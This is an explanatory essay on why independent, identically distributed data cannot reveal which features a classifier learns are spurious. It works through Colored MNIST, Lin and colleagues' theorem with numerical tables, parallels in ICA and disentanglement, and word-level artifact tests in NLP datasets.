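# Why independent, identically distributed data cannot show which features are biased, and what has to be added

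## Background: biased features and the assumption of identically distributed data

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, and the program can use any visible pattern that accompanies a label. Birds have a distinctive shape, and photographers often capture them against blue sky, so in many collections both the shape and the sky predict the label "bird". In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out that when both predict the training labels equally well, the examples give the classifier no reason to use one rather than the other.

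The choice of feature matters once the pictures change. A classifier that learned "blue background means bird" will miss a robin on a lawn, even though the robin still has a bird's shape, and will label an aeroplane in a blue sky as a bird. Yet it may have made almost no mistakes on the photographs it learned from.

Real classifiers rely on backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including birds, and trained networks on versions with the object removed. These networks named the missing object from the background alone about 40 to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The researchers also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Networks trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class,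 and networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 points less accurate.

Larger and more recent systems have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from questions about real images, and the best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting test correctly. The collection started from errors made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the test is deliberately hard and the figure doesn't measure everyday accuracy.

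### Examples from one distribution

Most machine learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example comes from the same fixed probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label, and that no example depends on another. *Lecture notes* (2026) gives the example of a set of cat and dog pictures, in which a stray toad comes from a different distribution and a repeated picture is not independent of its original. Neither condition requires P to represent the world in a balanced way. If nine in ten birds in P have sky behind them, i.i.d. sampling will reproduce that proportion.

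Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model f with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

minimize (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss penalizes wrong or unsure answers. This procedure has strong support for i.i.d. data, because statistical theory guarantees that suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable error as the amount of data grows (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*). The guarantee covers only new examples from P.

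Data often come from several environments, meaning settings such as hospitals or years that each have their own distribution. A biased feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes in other environments. An invariant feature keeps the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. Both definitions therefore depend on the choice of environments. For example, the sky would be a good sign of a bird for a camera that only ever pointed upwards.

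Many papers call a biased feature a "spurious feature" or a "shortcut", but they do not always mean the same thing by these terms. The literature review *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) found very few papers that define "spurious" in causal terms. Most relied on looser ideas, such as whether a feature is relevant to the task or whether a human would use it. The definition above is closest to the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

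*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The hospitals are the environments here, and the token is a biased feature. Accuracy on the new hospitals is out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data from a different distribution than the training data.

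Pooled data are data from several environments mixed with the environment labels removed. Their distribution is a weighted average of the separate ones, and random draws from it are again i.i.d. Pooling is common. For example, the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the record of what changes from one source to another. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the difference, which pooling hides, is a hint that grass is not part of being a cow.

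### Why held-out data cannot expose a biased feature

Engineers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which they set aside at random before training. This test detects overfitting, where a model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. It cannot detect reliance on a biased feature, because a random split gives the held-out and training examples the same distribution, so a feature that predicts the label in the training examples also predicts it in the held-out ones.

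Suppose that in a collection of bird and non-bird pictures, the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and so does the sky. A rule that follows the shape and one that follows the sky will both score about 90% on training and held-out pictures. The pictures on which they disagree do not favor either rule, since each is right on half of them. A million more pictures from the same source would only give more precise estimates of these equal accuracies.

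Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: look at the shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three pass a held-out test. The network used position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the objects and its accuracy fell to chance.

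This is why *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) treats overfitting and shortcut reliance as different kinds of problem. A test set from the same distribution as the training data is enough to estimate overfitting, but the harm from a shortcut depends on all the data a model might ever receive.

Held-out accuracy can even favour the model that relies more on a biased feature. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with randomised backgrounds. The second was 17.3 points more accurate on test photographs with random backgrounds, but less accurate on ordinary ones. An engineer choosing between them by held-out accuracy on ordinary photographs would therefore have kept the first, which relies more on backgrounds.

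### Causal diagrams

Researchers usually turn to causes to explain why one relation should last and another should not. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an assignment, which is a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and an independent random noise term. The model can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the diagram must not contain loops. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine whose boiler pressure determines the reading on a barometer. Somebody who breaks the barometer and forces it to zero changes the reading but not the pressure. The reading therefore predicts the pressure only while nobody tampers with the barometer.

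Two diagrams with three variables are enough for most of the argument about biased features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, use both:

- X₁ → Y → X₂
- X₂ → Y → X₁

In the first, the feature X₁ causes the label Y, which causes the feature X₂. In the second, X₂ causes Y, which causes X₁.

In the first diagram, Y depends only on X₁ and noise. If a new environment changes how Y produces X₂, for example by making X₂ noisier, the probability of each label given X₁ stays the same, but the probability of each label given X₂ changes, because inferring Y from X₂ depends on how Y produces X₂. An environment where some values of X₁ are more common has a similar effect, because it changes how common each label is, and inferring Y from X₂ depends on that too. In the second diagram, the same reasoning makes X₂ the invariant feature and X₁ the biased one.

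Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove the general version for linear models. If interventions change only variables other than the label, the label's assignment and noise are the same in every environment, and so is its distribution given its direct causes. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of an intervention. The result holds only if the set of direct causes is complete and nothing intervenes on the label itself. A hospital that adopts a new definition of pneumonia breaks the second condition, and then no feature of the X-ray is guaranteed to keep the same relationship to the label.

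A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how ordinary training can favor a feature that fails in a new environment. Let X₁ be random with variance v, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance v, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. One environment has v = 10 and another has v = 20. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1 in both environments. From X₂ alone, the multiplier is v/(v + ½), which is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. The best linear fit using both features puts a weight of v/(v + 1) on X₂, which is at least 0.9 here, and almost none on X₁. X₂ is nearly a copy of the label, so it predicts the label better than X₁, which causes the label, but the predictions become useless if X₂ is fixed at a million in a later environment.

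The same pattern appears outside toy models. Schölkopf and colleagues consider weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the two countries, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be similar because the physics is the same. The expected altitude at a given temperature need not be similar in the two countries.

All of this assumes that mechanisms can change one at a time. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes this as interventions being local. It also requires knowing the diagram. Kaddour and colleagues warn that widely used assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, can be impossible to verify from data, and Lin and colleagues prove that a single pooled distribution can fit both diagrams above.

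For photographs, even the direction of the causal arrow between image and label is open to dispute. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) argues that the label causes the image, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues have one character argue that the image causes the label, because an annotator looks at the pixels and then writes down a label. On that view, the shape of a bird is a cause of the label "bird". The background doesn't fit neatly into either diagram. It is more natural to treat the animal's surroundings, as Kaddour and colleagues do, as an unobserved common cause, which puts trees and branches into pictures of birds.

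### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues avoided such disputes by writing the causal process themselves. Their test case, Colored MNIST, starts from the greyscale digits of MNIST and has since become a standard benchmark. For each image they proceed as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
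3. Copy the final label and flip the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

| Environment | Digit shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

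Apart from random flips at each step, the digit determines the label and the label determines the colour. The data therefore follow the first of the two diagrams, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses the same recipe, with 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment.

In an equal mix of the training environments, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 75% of the time. When the two disagree, colour is right about two times in three, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data uses only colour. This rule would also beat the shape rule by ten percentage points on held-out images from the pool. In the test environment, however, the colour rule is right 10% of the time, while the shape rule is still right 75% of the time.

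The results of ordinary training roughly match this arithmetic. In the original experiment, it produced a network with 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule can be expected to exceed 85% on new images from the pooled training environments, so the extra two points reflect some memorising of flipped labels. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test, so the shape was learnable.

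The benchmark is harsher than most real changes of setting. Its designers deliberately made the biased feature the stronger of the two and then reversed it, whereas grass behind cows usually just becomes less common. They also chose which feature to count as invariant, and once the environments are mixed, the images don't show which one they chose.

### Inductive bias

The word "bias" has a second, unrelated use in this field. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Unlike a biased feature, it is a property of the method rather than the data, and it can come from the structure of the network, the training procedure or an explicit preference for simple rules.

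Every learning method has an inductive bias, since finite examples never determine what to predict for all new inputs. This bias may lead the method towards the invariant feature or the biased one. In the experiment with stars and moons, a fully connected network, in which each pixel has its own separate connections, learned the biased feature, which was position. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, would have prevented this shortcut, even though the images would still have contained the biased feature.

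## The shared starting point: one distribution fits opposite accounts of the bias

The convolutional design would have been a handicap on a task that depended on position. Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data cannot show which kind of task a learning method has been given. They describe two data-generating processes whose pooled data have exactly the same distribution, even though the biased feature in one is the invariant feature in the other. Researchers with very different remedies start from this result or a similar one, and disagree mainly about what to add to the data.

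### Two processes with the same pooled data

The example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, each of which is either 0 or 1. The data come in equal parts from two environments.

In process A, X₁ is a fair coin toss. Y copies X₁ with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the opposite value. X₂ copies Y with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. These are the rates in Colored MNIST. The arrows run X₁ → Y → X₂, so X₁ is the invariant feature and X₂ is the biased one.

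In process B, X₂ is the coin toss. Y copies X₂ with probability 0.85, and X₁ copies Y with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second. The arrows run X₂ → Y → X₁, so X₂ is now the invariant feature and X₁ the biased one.

To compare the processes, consider how often each feature matches the label. In process A, X₁ matches 75% of the time in both environments, and X₂ matches (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 85% of the time on average. In process B, X₂ matches 85% of the time in both environments, and X₁ matches (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 75% of the time on average. Separate noise terms decide the two matches, and only one of the two rates changes between environments, so the probabilities multiply even after pooling. Both processes therefore give:

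- both features match the label: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only X₁ matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only X₂ matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

In each case, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because both processes start from a fair coin and the noise affects 0 and 1 in the same way. The probability of each of the eight combinations of X₁, X₂ and Y is therefore the same under both processes, and i.i.d. data can reveal only these probabilities.

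The next table shows the expected counts for 10,000 examples, with 5,000 from each environment.

| | Both match | Only X₁ | Only X₂ | Neither | X₁ matches | X₂ matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 3,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 250 | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, environment 2 | 3,375 | 375 | 1,125 | 125 | 75% | 90% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 3,400 | 600 | 850 | 150 | 80% | 85% |
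| Process B, environment 2 | 2,975 | 525 | 1,275 | 225 | 70% | 85% |
| Pool from either process | 6,375 | 1,125 | 2,125 | 375 | 75% | 85% |

The two rows for process A add up to the pool, and so do the two rows for process B.

Now suppose that in a new environment the biased feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The accuracy of three simple rules would be:

| Rule | Pooled training data | New environment, process A | New environment, process B |
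|---|---|---|---|
| Follow X₁ | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Follow X₂ | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | 80% | 42.5% | 47.5% |

The training column is the same under both processes, so it can't be used to choose between the last two columns. Ordinary training would pick X₂, the more accurate feature, which is right under process B but disastrous under process A. Hedging between the features with the coin-tossing rule does worse than a blind guess in both cases. Lin and colleagues also built a reversed version of Colored MNIST that follows process B, with colour as the invariant feature and shape as the biased one.

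### Why more data or a cleverer split cannot decide

More data from the same pool would only sharpen the estimates of the eight probabilities, on which the two processes agree exactly.

Several methods take the more promising approach of trying to recover the lost environments. They divide the pool into groups and look for a feature whose relation to the label is the same in each group. The table of counts shows that the same 10,000 examples can be divided so that either feature is stable. In one division, X₁ stays at 75% while X₂ changes by ten points, and in the other, X₂ stays at 85% while X₁ changes by ten points. A search for a division in which only one feature is stable will find both.

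Searching for the split across which the features' agreement with the label varies most is no better. If one group contains every example in which X₁ matches the label and the other contains the rest, X₁ matches 100% of the time in the first group and never in the second. It therefore looks extremely unstable, even if process A generated the data and X₁ is the invariant feature. Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method. If the split may depend on the label, on the input and label together, or on the identity of each example, some split makes the invariant features look unstable, and the method will not recover all of them.

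The pool also fits other accounts. In one, the label causes both features, and there are four equally common environments, one for each combination of a match rate of 0.7 or 0.8 for X₁ and 0.8 or 0.9 for X₂. The average rates are again 0.75 and 0.85, and because the two rates vary independently, the four products are the same as before. Both features are biased in this account. In another, there is only one environment, with fixed rates of 0.75 and 0.85, and neither feature is biased. The same data are therefore consistent with every answer about which features are biased.

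Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give a similar example for graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule). Each graph consists of two pieces. One piece mismatches the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the other mismatches it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both pieces mismatch the label 20% of the time, so swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. The paper proves that any learning algorithm must fail on at least one of two such sets of environments.

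Chen and colleagues assume that the same one of the two features is more informative about the label in every environment. They write that this assumption also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. It excludes their own tied example, but the arithmetic above suggests that it doesn't resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample. In process A the biased feature is stronger than the invariant one in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75%). In process B it is weaker in both (80% and 70%, against 85%). Both processes satisfy the assumption, and they still produce the same pooled distribution. To choose between them, one would also have to know whether the biased feature is the stronger or the weaker of the two. The method that Chen and colleagues propose gets this information from an assistant model, which has to be prone to following the biased feature.

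True environment labels would separate processes A and B, because they would show which feature's rate had changed. But the labels help only if the environments differ in the right way. If two hospitals both had rates of 75% and 85%, recording the hospital would add no information. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show for a linear model with Gaussian data that the invariant part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data when the environments do not shift the biased features. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) finds that a problem with no unique answer when environments are identical can sometimes have one when they differ.

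### The general theorem

The binary example is a special case of Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues. The theorem applies to any pooled distribution of inputs and labels that some causal process generated from invariant and biased features. It states that a second process generates the same distribution from a different set of invariant features, at least one of which was biased in the first process.

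The proof constructs the second process by swapping the roles of the features. With one feature of each kind, call the original invariant feature V and the original biased feature S. The construction then has four steps:

1. Draw S first, from the distribution it has in the pool. S is now the cause.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the label, with the probabilities that the pool gives for each label at that value of S. If 85% of the examples with S = 1 have the label 1, then a random number below 0.85 produces the label 1.
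3. Draw a second random number and use it in the same way to choose V, with the probabilities that the pool gives for V at those values of S and Y.
4. Assemble the input from V and S exactly as before, so that the same pair of features gives the same image.

Any joint distribution factors as P(V, S, Y) = P(S) × P(Y given S) × P(V given Y and S), so the result has the right distribution. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them for the biased features. Applying the steps to the pool from process A produces the average version of process B, where Y copies X₂ 85% of the time and X₁ copies Y 75% of the time.

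The proof reconstructs only the pool and doesn't specify the environments behind it, but these are easy to add. If V is not completely determined by Y and S, the probabilities in step 3 can be higher in one environment and lower in another, as long as they average to the pooled values, as the rates of 0.8 and 0.7 do in process B. The proof also allows V to depend directly on S as well as on Y in step 3, so the rival process may need an arrow that the original lacked. Someone with good reason to forbid that arrow, or to restrict the form of the functions and the noise, could rule out some of the rivals. This would not help in the binary example, because both processes have the same chain of arrows, only reversed.

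The theorem means that no method that uses only the pooled data can find the invariant features under every process, because each process has a rival that produces the same pooled data. A method can still succeed on some datasets. One that always follows the less accurate feature will succeed under process A, and one that always follows the more accurate feature will succeed under process B. Lin and colleagues believe that existing methods do well in the settings their inventors consider because those methods favor certain kinds of features, which happens to suit the data.

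The theorem does not make the rival accounts equally plausible. Most people would find it odd for blue sky to cause the label "bird", because they know roughly how annotators label photographs. But that knowledge comes from outside the data. Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction is similar, in that the same past observations support conflicting predictions.

### Not identifiable, or not defined?

This result has two interpretations. Either there is a fact about which feature is biased and the pooled data do not show it, or there is no such fact until somebody specifies a causal account, a set of conditions in which the classifier will work, or a purpose.

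On the first reading, this is a problem of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a program that simulates a coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same output as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The program has a definite value of μ, but that value can't be worked out from any number of printed heads and tails. On this reading, "process A or process B?" is the same kind of question.

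Lin and colleagues take this view. They acknowledge that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature, choose "direct cause of the label" as theirs, and state that the underlying causal model then determines which features count as invariant. Fokoué (2026) is more emphatic in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, treating the difference between causal and spurious features as part of how the world generates data. He says that inferring the effects of interventions from passive observation is mathematically impossible without further assumptions, however large the dataset or model. Chen and colleagues' claim is also about identifiability, because they assume throughout that each graph has a true invariant piece, although they call their graph problem "ill-posed", which sounds like the second reading.

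*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* comes closest to the second view. It accepts that statistics clearly defines a spurious correlation as one that isn't causal, but argues that this definition doesn't settle which correlations a model should use. In one of its examples, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range predicts brightness without causing it. The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable and could be useful for prediction. Fokoué's argument assumes at one point that a feature with an invariant relation to the label must be causal. The tide is a counterexample unless the environments include something like a tidal barrier, which changes the tide without affecting the moon.

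The review identifies, from 65 papers, four reasons that researchers give for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or it causes social or ethical harm. Some of these objections can apply without the others. All four apply to the X-ray network that recognised hospitals from a metal token. If every hospital placed the token identically on the scans of sicker patients, the network might generalize perfectly well and still rely on a correlation that is irrelevant to the task and that a human would not use.

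Others hold that which features are biased depends on the task. Teney and colleagues note that the bird photographs could equally be used for a task whose labels describe the background, and the bird's shape would then be the distraction. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform as desired. They point out that putting shape before colour is sensible for recognising birds, while the opposite can be sensible for traffic signs or medical images. Both papers still refer to the true causal mechanisms of a task, so they fall between the two readings. In their view, there is a fact about which features are biased once someone has chosen the task, but that choice need not be recorded in the data.

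Bias can also be defined relative to the conditions in which a classifier should work. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious variable is equally common, so that cows appear in deserts as often as in pastures. Robust features are the most compact summary of whatever predicts the label under this distribution, and a representation contains spurious features if it carries information beyond that summary. This definition is precise, but constructing the ideal distribution requires a list of the spurious variables. Someone who believes in process A would balance X₂ against the label, someone who believes in process B would balance X₁, and each would find their belief confirmed by the definition.

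*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) has the same limitation, because it takes the division into spurious and core features as given. It measures spuriousness by the information about the label that the spurious features have and the core features lack. In the pool from processes A and B, flipping X₂ at random one time in seven produces a feature that matches the label 75% of the time, just as X₁ does, so X₁ has no information about the label that X₂ lacks. X₂ has about 0.2 bits that X₁ lacks. The measure is therefore 0.2 bits if we name X₂ as the spurious feature and zero if we name X₁, whichever process generated the data. It can show how much a biased feature adds to the core features' information about the label, but only after someone has specified which feature is biased.

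The two readings are compatible, and both seem partly right. Given a definition and a set of environments, there is a fact about which process, A or B, generated the data, but the pooled data do not determine it. Even someone who knew it was process A would still have to choose between X₁ and X₂. X₂ matches the label more often than X₁ does in both training environments, and following it remains the better rule anywhere it matches more than 75% of the time. On the causal account, this relation can change. Whether it will change enough to matter depends on where people use the classifier.

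If the problem is identifiability, researchers can solve it with new kinds of evidence, such as records of which hospital each scan came from or an experiment that moves the objects in the pictures. But if the classifier is missing a purpose, the people who want it have to decide what it is for, because no measurement will supply one.

### Three related impossibility results

Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to older results in three fields. The first is causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from observations. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves that any joint distribution of two discrete variables X and Y can come from a causal model in which X causes Y and from another in which Y causes X, each with noise that is independent of the cause. *A Critical View of the Structural Causal Model* (2020) cites the same kind of result for any two random variables and concludes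 that samples from the joint distribution cannot in general show which variable is the cause. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that with more variables, a joint distribution can usually arise from several causal diagrams. The theorem on biased features applies this to a label with features on either side, where either feature can be the cause if the arrows can point either way.

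Assumptions about the form of the causal process can make the causal direction identifiable. If two standardized variables are Gaussian and their relation is linear, a regression of the first on the second fits exactly as well as a regression of the second on the first. But as Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the direction becomes identifiable if the variables are not Gaussian. It also becomes identifiable in most cases if the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus independent noise. Anyone who relies on these assumptions has to justify them for the data at hand.

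In the second field, independent component analysis (ICA), the goal is to recover independent hidden signals from observed mixtures. This is possible when the mixing is linear and the signals are not Gaussian, but not when the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function and the samples are i.i.d. A construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s shows why. Given two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, one replaces x₂ by its rank among all the cases with the same value of x₁, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. For every value of x₁, this rank is spread evenly over that range, so it is independent of x₁. The two therefore pass as independent signals, even if x₁ is really a mixture. The construction also works if one first replaces x₁ by almost any other combination of the two variables.

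The proof by Lin and colleagues reverses Darmois's construction. Darmois converts an observed variable into uniform noise by computing its conditional rank. Lin and colleagues start with uniform noise, treat it as a rank, and look up the label at that rank. In both cases, an arbitrary choice of starting variable still gives a complete and consistent account of the data.

The remedies are also similar. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the main one as observing an additional variable, such as a time index or an experimental condition, that changes the distributions of the hidden signals. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the signals must be independent within every time segment or condition, so each new segment or condition adds constraints that a false solution must meet. The alternative is to restrict the mixing function, for example by requiring the signals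 to influence the observations in directions at right angles to one another. This removes Darmois's solutions without an extra variable.

The third field is disentanglement, where a network has to learn a representation without labels in which each number corresponds to one factor of variation, such as the size or position of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible for arbitrary data. Suppose that size and position are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. But after a 30-degree rotation, each axis measures a mixture of size and position. The proof extends this to other independent factors by stretching each one into a bell curve, rotating,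 and reversing the stretch. The original factors and the mixed ones generate the same images, so a representation that separates one set must mix up the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not change this.

Locatello and colleagues are careful about the scope of their theorem, and the theorem on biased features requires the same care. Real images have structure, and a method whose built-in assumptions match that structure could still succeed. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. These results show that the difficulty arose in practice,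 but they cover only methods from the late 2010s on fairly simple images, so they cannot rule out that better-matched assumptions exist.

ICA and disentanglement usually involve no labels. Labels may well help to separate the features, but they don't show which feature is biased. In the example of processes A and B, X₁ and X₂ are already separate, as they would be after perfect disentanglement, and every example has a label, yet we still can't tell which of the two is biased. A network that learns from photographs must first separate the bird's shape from the sky behind it, and then needs some reason to prefer the shape.

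## The view that assumptions about the task make one dataset enough

The theorem of Lin and colleagues allows for every kind of causal process. Someone who knows from the task that certain processes don't occur can rule out the rival explanations that depend on them. That may leave only one explanation, even without data from anywhere else.

Researchers have tried to make one dataset enough by adding very different assumptions. Some language researchers assume that no single word should decide a text's label. In causal discovery, researchers often assume that each variable is a simple function of its causes plus a certain kind of noise. A recent proposal in learning theory relies on the assumption that the correct rule depends on few features.

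### No single word should decide the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that a sentence's meaning comes from how its words combine. The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a critic can also call a film an amazing waste of time, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues conclude that in a task meant to test understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each should have a probability of 50% given any one word. They call such a task a competency problem, and they count every real departure from even odds as an artifact of how people collected the data.

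If this is right, one dataset is enough to find the biased features, because anyone can count how often each word accompanies each label.

Gardner and colleagues also model how artifacts arise. Suppose a person draws reviews from an ideal, balanced source. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Half of the reviews with the word are positive and are all kept, while a fraction 1 − r of the negative half is kept. The share of positive reviews among those kept is therefore 1/(1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the estimate more precise, but it stays at 67%.

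To separate artifacts from chance, they compute a standard statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without an artifact. They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. The vocabulary has 28,000 words, and some would look suspicious by luck, so the researchers divided their 1% significance level by 28,000. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5. Four invented words show how the test behaves:

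| Appearances of the word | Share labelled "contradiction" | z | Artifact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 4.0 | No |
| 1,000 | 40% | 4.5 | No |
| 2,000 | 40% | 6.3 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 36% | 5.7 | Yes |

A very common word can fail the test with a share of only 36%. Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they correlate with a label, so they missed many words whose correlation is weak but reliable. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

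Trained networks pick up such correlations. Gardner and colleagues took a network trained on SNLI and gave it single words in place of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The network gave the label a higher probability when given the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for implication, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. With a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that a lone word is a strange input, so these figures may not reflect how the networks treat the same words in full sentences.

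Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the assumption treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". But it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" also reverses the sentiment of the sentence, which replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not.

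Eisenstein makes this precise with a toy grammar. Each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Pizza with a positive opinion and sushi with a negative one each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The food is a classic biased feature, and its correlation with opinion could easily be reversed in another group of diners.

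Setting α to zero removes the label's correlation with the food but not with the adjectives. Suppose that 90% of sentences of either sentiment avoid negation. Then 90% of positive sentences contain a favourable adjective ("was delicious"), as do 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). A favourable adjective therefore predicts a positive label 90% of the time, even though nobody selected the sentences in a biased way. For every word to be uninformative, people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Even then, the words would affect the label, because swapping the adjective or removing the negation would reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious requires knowledge of the task.

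In the toy sentences, the food adds no information about the label once the verb and the adjective are known, so a model trained in the ordinary way on enough sentences would learn to ignore it. But this holds only because Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label, as when an annotator reads a review and rates it. If the label records the writer's own opinion and the adjective is ambiguous, the food helps predict that opinion, and the model would use it. Eisenstein acknowledges that the direction of causation is often unclear.

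Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a similar distinction using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label. The name "Spielberg" in a film review has a low probability of both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" is rarely sufficient but often necessary, and even a perfect reader has to use it. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a network's internal representation, its performance fell significantly.

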